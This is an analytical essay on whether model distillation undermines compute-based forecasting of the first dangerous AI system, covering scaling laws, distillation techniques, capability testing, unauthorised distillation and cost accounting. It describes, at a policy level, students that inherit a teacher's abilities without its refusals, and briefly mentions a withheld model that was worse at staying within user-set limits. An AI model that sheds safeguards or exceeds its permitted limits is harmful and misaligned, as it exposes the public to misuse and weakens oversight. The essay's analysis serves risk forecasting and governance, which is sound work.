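# Does model distillation undermine warning of the first dangerous AI system, or only speed the spread of its capabilities?

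## Distillation, training compute and dangerous capability

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs, probabilities or judgments of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use distillation to give a small model much of a large model's ability without repeating the large model's training.

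Distillation seems to undermine the use of training compute to predict when dangerous AI will arrive. More capable models have generally taken more training compute, meaning more arithmetic operations during training, and a developer planning a very large training run has to secure the chips well in advance. An observer who knew roughly how much compute a dangerous ability required could expect it to appear when somebody trained a model at that scale, and not before. That expectation may be wrong if a small model can do what recently took a huge one.

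### Training compute

A language model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, and the parameters shift slightly to make that token more probable next time. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated the arithmetic this takes as

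$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where C is training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from two passes through the model. In the forward pass, which produces the probabilities, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much, so four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula omits some smaller terms, including a cost that grows with the length of text the model reads at once.

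The link between compute and capability is empirical. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token, and found that it declined smoothly as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 percent. The trend held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so developers could plan large runs with some confidence. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the law does not predict the point at which a model becomes able to do a particular task.

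In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. After controlling for release date and developer, they found that ten times the compute roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, enough to raise a model's score from 30 percent to about 49 percent. Among the highest-scoring models, they attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute. Their compute figures for the largest proprietary models are outside estimates, but compute remained the dominant factor when they excluded those models.

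In the same data, more compute raised the top scores, but the compute used to reach a given score fell sharply. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest training run by a major developer that reached a low fixed score, 15 percent after correction for guessing. Google's Flan UL2 passed it with about 10²³·¹ FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later passed it with about 10²¹·⁴, a fiftyfold reduction.

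Minitron belongs to a family of distilled models, and the 6ND formula counts only the compute used to train the student, which can be called own-run compute. Lineage compute also includes the compute used to train the teacher and generate its outputs, and it can be far larger. The fiftyfold fall reflects more than distillation. Mertens and colleagues attributed it about equally to methods shared across the field and methods particular to each developer, and they counted teacher models, better data and better engineering as developer-specific.

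### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes the classic form of distillation, applied to models that sort images and sounds into classes. Ordinary training gives a model only the correct label for each example. In distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a trained teacher model assigns to every label, including the wrong ones. For a picture of a BMW, the teacher might assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot". The ratios between these probabilities add information about which things resemble each other, which the correct label alone doesn't provide.

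The difficulty is that a good teacher is so confident that the wrong answers get probabilities close to zero, where they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by adding a temperature, T, to the formula that converts a model's raw scores z into probabilities q:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At T = 1, this is the usual conversion of raw scores into probabilities. A higher T makes the probabilities more even. Raw scores of 6, 3 and 0 become probabilities of about 95, 5 and 0.2 percent at T = 1, and about 67, 24 and 9 percent at T = 3. The order is the same, but the student can learn more from the second and third options at the higher T.

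Training then runs as follows. The teacher processes an example at the raised temperature and yields a probability p for each label. The student processes the same example at the same temperature and yields its own probabilities q. The training program computes a loss, which is lowest when the two sets agree, and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce it:

$$\text{loss} = -\,T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i \;-\; w \log q_{\text{correct}}$$

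The second term rewards the student for predicting the correct label, where one is known. It uses T = 1 and has a small weight, w. The factor T² compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the first term's gradients by a factor of about T². After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In another variant, they removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected its resulting bias against 3s, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

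For language models the labels are tokens, and the student matches the teacher's probabilities at each position in a text. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) list Google's Gemma and Gemini, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's AFM among the model families that have gained from this kind of distillation during their main training. They also cite one report in which it made the student worse. In their own experiments, a temperature of 1 gave the best students. They also fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, its training data and the quality of its teacher.

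Probability matching requires the most access to the teacher. The developer needs the teacher's scores for the whole vocabulary, or at least for the leading candidates. In the standard version, the teacher and student must also divide text into the same tokens. The teacher's owner can get these scores, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public).

### Training on text the teacher wrote

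A developer can also distill a teacher model using only the text it outputs, without its probabilities. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher write an answer to each, usually discards the poor answers, and trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, as it would with text written by people. If the teacher writes out its intermediate reasoning, the student trains on that too.

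Distilled models can perform strikingly well for their size. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports scores on AIME'24, a set of problems from a demanding mathematics contest for American high-school students. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 60 percent after training on a 32-billion-parameter teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts. Another 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, reached 86 percent. Gains slow as the data grow. Thinking Machines estimated that its own student would have needed about 2 million prompts to go from 60 to 70 percent.

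Text of this kind shows the student only situations that the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake, it must continue from a passage unlike anything in its training, and its errors can compound. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a worst-case result from research on imitation in which total error grows with the square of the task's length. They also note that a student can nearly match its teacher's style of answering while remaining less competent. Both points matter for dangerous abilities, many of which consist of long chains of steps.

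### Having the teacher grade the student

On-policy distillation addresses that weakness by reversing who writes. The student writes an answer to a prompt. The teacher then reads the answer and, for each token, computes how probable it would have been to choose that token at that point. Where the student favoured a token more strongly than the teacher did, the training program makes the token less likely in future, and where the teacher favoured it more, the program makes it more likely. The signal at each token is the difference between two logarithms:

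$$\log \pi_{\text{student}}(x_t) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t)$$

Here π stands for the probability that each model gives to the token x at position t.

Thinking Machines illustrates the procedure with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts, but a small student model treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning but barely penalised the wrong final answer, because it followed from what came before.

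The method needs little computation because the teacher gives feedback on every token. According to figures Thinking Machines cites from Alibaba's Qwen team, an 8-billion-parameter student reached 74.4 percent on AIME'24 after 1,800 hours of processor time with teacher grading. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns only from whether it solved them, took 17,920 hours to reach 67.6 percent from a similar start. In both cases the student had already been through its main training and a round of distillation on teacher-written text, so the hours cover only the last stage of training.

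The access requirement falls between those of the other two methods, because the teacher has to supply a probability for each token the student chose but not for the alternatives. The training software described in *Miles v0.1* (2026) also requires the two models to divide text into tokens in the same way. Song and Zheng describe looser versions that work from text alone. These reward the student for a whole answer that meets criteria drawn from the teacher's answers, so the feedback is less detailed. When grading, a teacher may also give poor guidance on how to continue an answer that starts out badly wrong.

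### What counts as a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could contribute substantially to large-scale harm, either through human misuse or through the system's own uncontrolled actions. The two usual examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. The cyber concern is a model that can find unknown software flaws, write code to exploit them, and break into and move through a well-defended network with little human help. The biological concern is a model whose guidance would enable people to make a biological weapon they could not have made without it.

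Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters around them, but a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, and someone who removes these safeguards can use that capability. Developers therefore often test versions with the safeguards switched off.

To test for cyberattack capability, testers can put a model in an isolated network with tools and a target, and record how far it gets. In biology, testers can't let a model attempt the real task, so they ask it questions about laboratory problems, have specialists examine it, and run trials that compare what novices achieve with and without its help. The developer then compares the results with a threshold it has set for treating the capability as present. A model that fails may still have the capability, because more attempts, better tools or more computation when the model is run can turn a failure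 into a success.

None of the scores on mathematics problems or multiple-choice exams comes from a test of this kind. A student that matches its teacher on AIME'24 may do much worse than the teacher in a long intrusion, and only a separate test of the student would show whether it does. A student could also retain a dangerous skill even if it falls short of its teacher in other areas. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes distillation as unable to reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities but able to preserve chosen skills in a cheaper system.

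### Distillation with and without permission

Much distillation takes place inside a single company. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, writes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading laboratories "routinely distill their own models" into smaller and cheaper versions for customers. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for such laboratories, counts both this and distillation from an open model whose licence permits it as authorised distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026). Unauthorised distillation, which the Forum calls adversarial, means training a student on a model's outputs without the permission of that model's developer, often in breach of the terms of use. Anthropic has accused three Chinese rivals of doing this to Claude.

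The technique is the same in both cases, and its legal status is unsettled. The Straits Times notes that distillation is not illegal, but American officials have warned that some of it may amount to theft of intellectual property. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* quotes an advisory from three American security agencies that calls distillation "a legitimate and useful technique" and in the same sentence accuses Chinese companies of abusing it on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry denied the charge and said American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models.

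Permission affects which methods a developer can use. A company distilling its own model can use the model's probabilities, text and grading, while an outsider working from a closed model usually has only the text. According to the Frontier Model Forum, what the student gains also depends partly on how many outputs the outsider can collect and how much compute is available for training on them.

The Forum and Anthropic both warn that an unauthorised student is likely to acquire its teacher's skills without the teacher's refusals. They have a commercial interest in this claim and offer no experiment to support it, but it is plausible because a set of good answers to programming problems contains few examples of a model declining to help. The same would be true of a student trained with full permission on an open-weight model's programming answers, so whether a small model has safeguards depends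 on whether its developer adds them.

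## Warning of a first crossing and tracking of its spread

### The two dates and the lag

A person who asks for warning of a dangerous capability may want to know when any AI system will first have it, or when people with modest budgets will be able to get it. Call the capability c, for example breaking into a well-defended network. F, the first crossing, is the date at which any system anywhere first has c. A is the date at which somebody can first obtain c for at most a cost k. The lag is the time between them:

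$$L = A - F$$

Each capability has one F but many values of A, one for each budget k, which could be that of a university, a criminal group or a medium-sized company. k covers only what the later developer pays, not what someone else spent on a teacher model. A can't come before F, since nobody can obtain an ability that no system has.

Distillation can make A earlier without changing F, as some invented figures show. Suppose a company finishes training the first system with c in January 2028, after spending $640 million on compute, and the cost of training such a system from scratch halves every six months. The cost falls to $10 million after six halvings, or three years, so a developer with that budget has to wait until January 2031. That date is A, and the lag is 36 months. Now suppose another company collects the first system's answers to programming and security problems and, in October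 2028, uses them to train a student that also has c, spending $10 million. A moves to October 2028 and the lag shrinks to nine months. F is still January 2028, because the second company had nothing to copy until the first system existed.

Which date matters depends on what the warning is for. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Toner, separates policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed capability. Watching the largest training runs can show how quickly AI is advancing, but stopping novices from engineering smallpox in a garage means dealing with a fixed level of ability that keeps getting cheaper. Toner argues that restricting access to such an ability becomes more invasive and less effective over time, and that governments should use the period before it spreads to build defences.

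She calls that period the adaptation buffer. It differs slightly from the lag because it starts when people know or can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do, which may be before F. If forecasters had convinced governments in January 2027 that the system in the example was coming, governments would have had 21 months to prepare before October 2028 instead of nine. Toner's suggestions for using the time include screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the general aim as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability.

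Nobody knows how long a new capability will take to spread until it has spread, so people estimate the lag from older capabilities. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a forward-looking gap (how long a follower will take to reach today's best level) from a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level). Most published figures are backward-looking, including the one in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which puts China's best models six and a half months behind American ones. Using that figure for a new capability assumes that followers will keep catching up at the same rate. The figure is also an average over many tests, and a follower can catch up in programming while remaining well behind in biology.

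### Why large investors should cross first

The main theoretical case for expecting the first crossing in a large training run comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They treat a model's performance, p, as a function of the money its developer invests in training compute, i:

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

The function f_h converts dollars into arithmetic operations and depends on the price of hardware. f_a converts those operations into performance and depends on the quality of the training methods. Performance is a direct technical measure, such as loss. A capability is something the model can do in the world, and Pilz and colleagues assume it appears once performance passes some threshold.

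Reaching a given level of AI performance gets cheaper as hardware and training methods improve. According to estimates, the number of operations a dollar buys on AI hardware doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates would halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell at close to that rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Costs for language models may not fall at the same rate.

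Such efficiency improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed amount of money buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders also keep advancing. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a secondary company and an individual, none of whom can at first train a model with "Capability X". The large investor gets the capability after one efficiency improvement, the company after a second, and the individual after a third. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that by the time the company has X, the large investor may have something more dangerous.

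The large investor comes first for a simple reason. Every developer faces the same functions, and performance rises with investment, so on any given date the developer with the most money has the best model and passes any threshold before the rest. The model also gives the lag when there is no distillation. If the cost of reaching the threshold halves every h months, and the first system cost I, then

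$$L = h \times \log_2 (I/k)$$

With h at six months, I at $640 million and k at $10 million, this gives the 36 months of the invented example.

Most improvements in training methods would change F as well as A. A technique that halves costs lets a small company catch up, and it also lets the leading company reach c sooner. Distilling a system that already has c doesn't give the leading company a similar shortcut, because it has no better system to learn from. Distillation therefore produces an access effect for c without a matching performance effect. It may still have an indirect performance effect. Heim and Huang, writing about the Chinese developer DeepSeek for the newsletter ChinaTalk, note that companies use existing models to generate training data for their next ones. If that helps the leaders, F comes earlier, although a large training run still produces the first system.

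### What the model assumes

Pilz and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that each actor's investment stays constant, that everyone has equal access to improvements in efficiency, and that each actor has only the capabilities of the models it trains itself. Distillation violates the last assumption because a student model's developer benefits from a model that someone else trained. Released parameters and theft also violate it, and Pilz and colleagues discuss both when they relax the assumption. All three routes shorten the time to A, but each starts from a system that already exists.

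Large investors fare better if investment is not assumed to stay constant. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the companies that already spent the most.

Equal access to methods matters more for F. A small developer with a secret technique could cross first if the technique made up for its smaller budget. In the invented example, a developer with $10 million would have to get more than 64 times as much from each dollar as the leader to cross first. Pilz and colleagues expect unequal access to favour the large investors in practice, because those companies hire more researchers and increasingly keep their methods secret. Heim and Huang argue that DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips, probably needed far more hardware than that to find its efficient methods by trial and error. They note that it had run Asia's first cluster of 10,000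 Nvidia A100 chips and reportedly had 50,000 of a later type. Larger companies could also apply the same methods on larger clusters.

The model also assumes no ceiling on performance. Programs that read handwritten digits have been above 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute brings almost no benefit there and small developers have caught up. Such a ceiling wouldn't change who crossed the dangerous threshold first, provided the threshold lay below it. But it would remove the leaders' later advantage, which defenders may be counting on if they plan to use stronger models to find software flaws before attackers with weaker ones do.

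Pilz and colleagues present a conceptual model and say the slopes of its curves are not empirical claims. They cite GPT-4 as an example of large investors reaching new capabilities first. It was the first training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and it showed abilities in mathematics and programming that earlier models had lacked. This example fits the model but doesn't test it, because it can't show that a smaller run with other methods would have failed.

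### The argument that distillation only speeds spread

The model gives the core of an argument that distillation is no threat to warning of the first crossing:

1. A student gets the capability from a teacher that already has it.
2. Such a teacher needs frontier compute, meaning a training run among the largest of its time.
3. So the first system with the capability is a large-compute system.
4. People who forecast from training compute are trying to date that system.

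Distillation therefore leaves the warning intact and affects only how soon others get the capability.

A student may have learned from another student, but the capability still traces back to a large-compute system. Each teacher had the capability before its student did, so the chain must begin with a system that acquired it without a teacher. If acquiring it that way takes frontier compute, that first system came out of a very large run. This holds however little compute students need, because each student still comes after its teacher.

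The claim that students get the capability from their teachers is the most open to counterexamples. A student might gain a capability that none of its teachers had, either by learning from several teachers with different strengths or by training further through trial and error after distillation. A later section examines this possibility. The argument fails for any capability that first appears in a student.

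The claim about compute is well supported as a generalisation, and developers' budgets differ widely. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But the fact that large runs usually produce the best models doesn't rule out a smaller run producing a particular dangerous ability. Pilz and colleagues themselves name specialised biological tools as an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train the language model GPT-3. They suggest that similar tools could help in developing biological weapons. Such a tool could be the first dangerous system of its kind without a large run or a teacher model, so this weakness has nothing to do with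 distillation. Whether small distilled models are evidence that ordinary small runs could also come first is a separate question.

To forecast when a capability will first appear, an observer has to estimate how large a training run it requires and when somebody will carry out a run of that size. Distillation doesn't change when large runs happen, but it can distort the estimate of the required size if the observer bases it on the compute used in distilled models' own training runs.

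If distillation leaves the warning intact, the warning is still only as good as it was before. A forecaster could predict to within a few months when a company will train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP without knowing whether that model will be able to take over a hospital's network.

### Who receives the warning

The company that trains the first dangerous system is in the best position to know about it, because it decides when the training run starts and can test the model before anyone outside has access. But it may not notice the danger. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only once many people, including malicious ones, are using the model.

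A government can anticipate a very large training run if it tracks chip purchases and data centre construction. To learn what the finished model can do, it must run its own tests or rely on the developer. Heim and Pilz therefore urge large developers to warn governments and suggest formal arrangements for sharing the information. The public usually learns last, from a release, a company announcement or the press.

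Officials and the public can have different access to a powerful model, as happened after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed security specialists with its ability to find and exploit software flaws. *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, says that Anthropic confined Mythos to a closed consortium called Project Glasswing and said it was working closely with federal, state and local representatives. OpenAI opened special versions of its own models, with fewer guardrails, to vetted government bodies at every level, and held a workshop in Washington that included the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Officials could try such models for themselves, while the public knew that the models existed but had to take the companies' word for what they could do.

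News of a first crossing is also a warning of spread. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model had a certain level of capability related to biological weapons. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called this a leading indicator that models with dangerous capabilities would become widespread. OpenAI's head of national security policy similarly described the latest models to CNN as a chance to fix vulnerabilities before such tools reach people who would misuse them.

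Companies also warn governments directly about distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have pressed the American government to act against Chinese companies that distil their top models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, and officials have threatened sanctions in response. The companies have an obvious commercial reason to give this warning, though that doesn't make it false. The warning concerns the spread of existing capabilities and gives a government no information about when the next capability will first appear.

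### A teacher that stays private

Suppose the company in the invented example never releases its $640 million system, but uses it to train a small student that it releases in October 2028. Outsiders then see c for the first time in a model that cost $10 million to train. If they mistake the student for the first system with c, they will date that system nine months too late and underestimate its cost by a factor of 64. They might well conclude that dangerous capabilities no longer need large training runs.

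Meta's Llama 4 models followed part of this pattern. On 5 April 2025 the company released two models, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) credits their quality to distillation from a much larger model, Behemoth, which was still in training. Behemoth has nearly two trillion parameters and uses 288 billion of them for each token, compared with 17 billion for Maverick. Nusca (2025) wrote in Fortune that Meta had delayed Behemoth until June and then until "fall or later". Analytics India Magazine, citing the New York Times, reported that by July Meta had finished training the model, delayed it because of poor internal performance and stopped testing it. The computing specialist Lockwood records in *Llama 4* that Meta abandoned Behemoth without releasing it. The company's next model was Muse Spark (Fortune, April 2026). A Meta spokesperson said in BusinessGhana's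 *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* that the company had never released everything it developed.

So a student can be released to the public even if its teacher never is. But Llama 4 falls short of the worrying case in two ways. First, Meta announced Behemoth's size and test scores on the day it released the students, so outsiders knew a larger teacher existed. They could use 6ND, with the 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens that Lockwood gives, to estimate its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Second, Behemoth was not ahead of the field. It trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on several tests, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Any dangerous capability Behemoth had was therefore probably already present in one of those models.

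Meta "codistilled" Maverick, training it on the probabilities of a larger model, Behemoth, during Behemoth's main training run. When a student and teacher train side by side, the lag between them inside the company can be close to zero. The student might even finish its last stages of training and become able to carry out some task before the unfinished teacher could, which would make the student the first system with that capability. But the teacher's large run would already be under way, so anyone watching for large runs would already have been warned.

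A more recent case looks similar from the outside. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was worse at staying within limits set by users, and then released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. Customers had the cheaper model while the more capable one stayed inside the company, whether or not either was distilled from the other. Heim and Huang argue more generally that leading American companies keep their best capabilities private, so public test scores don't fully show progress.

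When the teacher stays private and has finished training, the student is not the first model to cross the danger threshold. The developer gets warning of the first crossing if it tests the teacher. The government gets that warning only if the developer reports the result or the law requires a report on unreleased models. The public finds out late, and hears about the student instead of the teacher. Another Lawfare article makes a related criticism of government review that focuses on deployment, arguing that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use only internally.

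### A guarded teacher and an unguarded student

Suppose a developer releases a model with c behind safeguards, and another company trains a student on the model's harmless answers without adding safeguards of its own. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, such a student may learn skills from ordinary programming and defensive security work that are also useful for cyberattacks.

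Under the definition of F, the teacher still crosses first, because with its safeguards switched off it had c before the student existed. But the student gives criminals a capability they could not readily use in the teacher. For misuse by criminals, the date that matters is when someone outside the developer's control can first use c without safeguards.

The student may not be the system that sets that date. An attacker could gain access to the teacher earlier through open release or theft, both of which *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes as routes by which dangerous models proliferate, or by defeating the teacher's safeguards. If none of these happens, the student is the first unguarded system with c, although the teacher had c before it.

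The developer and the government can use training compute to forecast that a system with c is coming, but not when an unguarded version will follow, because that depends on how much of the teacher's output a distiller can collect and what the distiller does with it. Developers have some influence over this timing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent, though the figure is the company's own. Each extra answer helps a distiller less than the one before, so losing 90 percent of the data probably removes less than 90 percent of the benefit. Such defences may delay A, but they don't affect F.

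The public is in the weakest position to judge the danger. People may see a widely used model refuse dangerous requests for months and conclude that the danger is under control, while time is running out before a student model without safeguards appears.

How much the safeguards matter depends on the danger. If the concern is misuse by terrorists or criminals, the arrival of an unguarded version may be the more important date. But the danger from systems that act against their developers' wishes begins with the first capable one, even if it never leaves the company. Toner likewise offers adaptation as an answer to misuse and is much less confident that it would work against systems people can't control.

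### Harm that needs many copies

Some abilities, such as carrying on a convincing fraudulent conversation, do serious damage only at scale. A million copies of a model doing this at once could overwhelm banks and the police. Searching all commonly used software for exploitable flaws would also require running a model at scale. For such abilities, the cost of running the model matters as well as the cost of training it.

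Distillation reduces that running cost. At two operations per active parameter, Behemoth needs about 5.8 × 10¹¹ operations per token and Maverick about 3.4 × 10¹⁰. By that count alone, the same chips could produce 17 times as many tokens with the student. Prices can fall by similar steps, whether through distillation or some other method. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists a price per token one-fifth that of the flagship GPT-6 Astra. Company figures reported in Digital Trends put the average cost on a set of scientific tasks at $5.47 per task for Sol and $23.80 for Astra, which still scored higher.

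Whether the student counts as first now depends on how many copies of the teacher anyone could run. Suppose the fraud needs a million simultaneous conversations, and the largest developer could run only 100,000 copies of the teacher on all its chips. The same chips could run two million copies of a student that needs a twentieth of the computing power. No system could carry out the fraud before the student existed, so the student is the first system with that capability, and distillation has changed F. The premise that a student gets its capability from a teacher that already has it is false here, because the teacher could hold one such conversation but nobody could run enough copies of it to hold a million at once.

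If the largest developer could have run a million copies of the teacher, the first crossing came with the teacher, and the student only let others do the same. Pilz and colleagues observe that compute determines both how capable a developer's model is and how many copies it can run, so the largest investors have an advantage in both.

Tests on a single copy would show the developer that the skill exists. Neither the developer nor a government could predict from training compute alone when the mass version would arrive. They would also need to know how much computing power each copy uses, how many chips are available and what they cost to rent. Governments could also watch for the large amount of hardware needed to run a million copies. Heim and Huang expect limits on compute to be a real barrier to mass surveillance but much less of one to applications that serve a single user. Pilz and colleagues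 suggest that large cloud companies could check who their customers are and shut down harmful systems. These measures would do little against a small group that needs one copy of a model to help it make a pathogen, or against a fraud that runs on thousands of stolen home computers. The public could first face the danger when the price falls on a model whose abilities are already familiar.

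## What a student costs when its teacher is counted

A $10 million student that copies a $640 million system is a bargain for its developer if somebody else has already paid for the system. If a company had to train the teacher just to produce that student, it would pay $650 million for the pair, and ordinary training might have produced an equally good small model for less. The combined total also affects warning of the first dangerous system. If developers could reach a new capability with less total compute by training a teacher and distilling it than by training a model directly, forecasts based on the size of ordinary training runs would predict that system too late.

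### A law for the student's loss

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied this with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Their students learned only from the teacher's probabilities and not from the token that actually came next. In some experiments they kept the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and data, and in others they kept the student fixed and varied the teacher. They fitted this formula to 697 results:

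$$L_S = L_T + g \times h$$

Here h depends on the student's size and data, and g on how good the teacher is, both in itself and relative to the student:

$$h = \left(A\,N_S^{-\alpha} + B\,D_S^{-\beta}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$$g = L_T^{-c}\,\left[1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{d\,\tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f}\right]^{-kf}$$

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens it is trained on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on that many tokens. A, B, c, d, f, k and the Greek letters are constants fitted to the data.

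The product g × h measures how far the student falls short of its teacher. h shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more text, so a student with unlimited size and data would end up at the teacher's loss. g grows as the teacher improves, so a student trails a better teacher by a wider margin. (In some runs a student overtook a weak teacher, which the formula can't express and a later section takes up.)

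Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so neither appears in the formula. A large teacher with little training and a small teacher with a lot of training should therefore produce equally good students if the teachers' losses are equal. The formula's predictions were within about 1 percent of the measured losses, even when the researchers fitted it to weaker models and applied it to stronger ones.

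### Why a better teacher can yield a worse student

As the teacher improved, the student's loss fell and then rose, a pattern researchers call the capacity gap. With the published constants, the formula gives a student with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens a loss of about 2.25 when the teacher's own loss is 2.2, about 2.20 when it is 2.0, and about 2.25 when it is 1.6. The last figure is an extrapolation, because no teacher in the experiments had a loss as low as 1.6. Ordinary training, without a teacher, would bring the student to about 2.24.

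Busbridge and colleagues prove that enlarging the teacher can make the student worse in a simplified setting. Both models have to learn a sum of many patterns. The teacher can represent the first m patterns and the student the first n, and each model has a limit on the total strength of the patterns it holds. While m is below n, enlarging the teacher helps both models. Once m passes n, the teacher uses some of its limited strength on patterns the student can't represent. The patterns they share can then become weaker in the teacher, and the student copies the weaker version.

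The same rise and fall appeared in small networks that the researchers trained on an artificial puzzle, both when they enlarged the teacher and when they trained a large teacher of fixed size on more data. The problem is therefore a mismatch in how much the teacher and student can learn, which depends only partly on their size.

The effect was known in image recognition well before large language models. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), the largest teacher produced the least accurate student, which also disagreed with its teacher most often. The student seemed to do poorly because it could not imitate the teacher, not because imitating it well brought no benefit.

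So a stronger frontier model doesn't automatically make the next generation of small models stronger. A developer can choose a weaker teacher or distill in stages through models of intermediate size, an approach Busbridge and colleagues cite from earlier work.

### The cost equation

Distillation has up to three costs. With two operations per parameter for a forward pass and six for training, the total is approximately

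$$C \approx 6N_S D_S + a \times 2N_T D_S + b \times 6N_T D_T$$

The first term is the student's training. The second is teacher inference, the forward pass in which the teacher computes its probabilities for each token the student trains on. The third is the teacher's training, where N_T is its parameter count and D_T its number of training tokens. The switches a and b are 1 if the developer counts the corresponding term and 0 if not. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count of operations per token because the approximation is poor for small models.

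Take a teacher with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and a student with 10 billion parameters that trains on 1 trillion tokens. The student's own run takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. Teacher inference adds 10²⁴, about 17 times as much, because the large model has to process every token the small one learns from. The teacher's training took 4.5 × 10²⁵. The two switches give four scenarios:

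| Scenario | When it applies | Total compute (FLOP) | Student's own run as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | The teacher exists and its probabilities are free or already stored | 6 × 10²² | 100% |
| Teacher inference | The teacher exists but must still process the student's training text | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | 5.7% |
| Teacher pretraining | The developer must train a teacher, but can store its probabilities and reuse them | 4.51 × 10²⁵ | 0.13% |
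| Teacher pretraining and inference | The developer trains a teacher for a single student | 4.61 × 10²⁵ | 0.13% |

The student's lineage compute is therefore about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who counted only the student's own training run would underestimate the compute behind the model by a factor of nearly 770.

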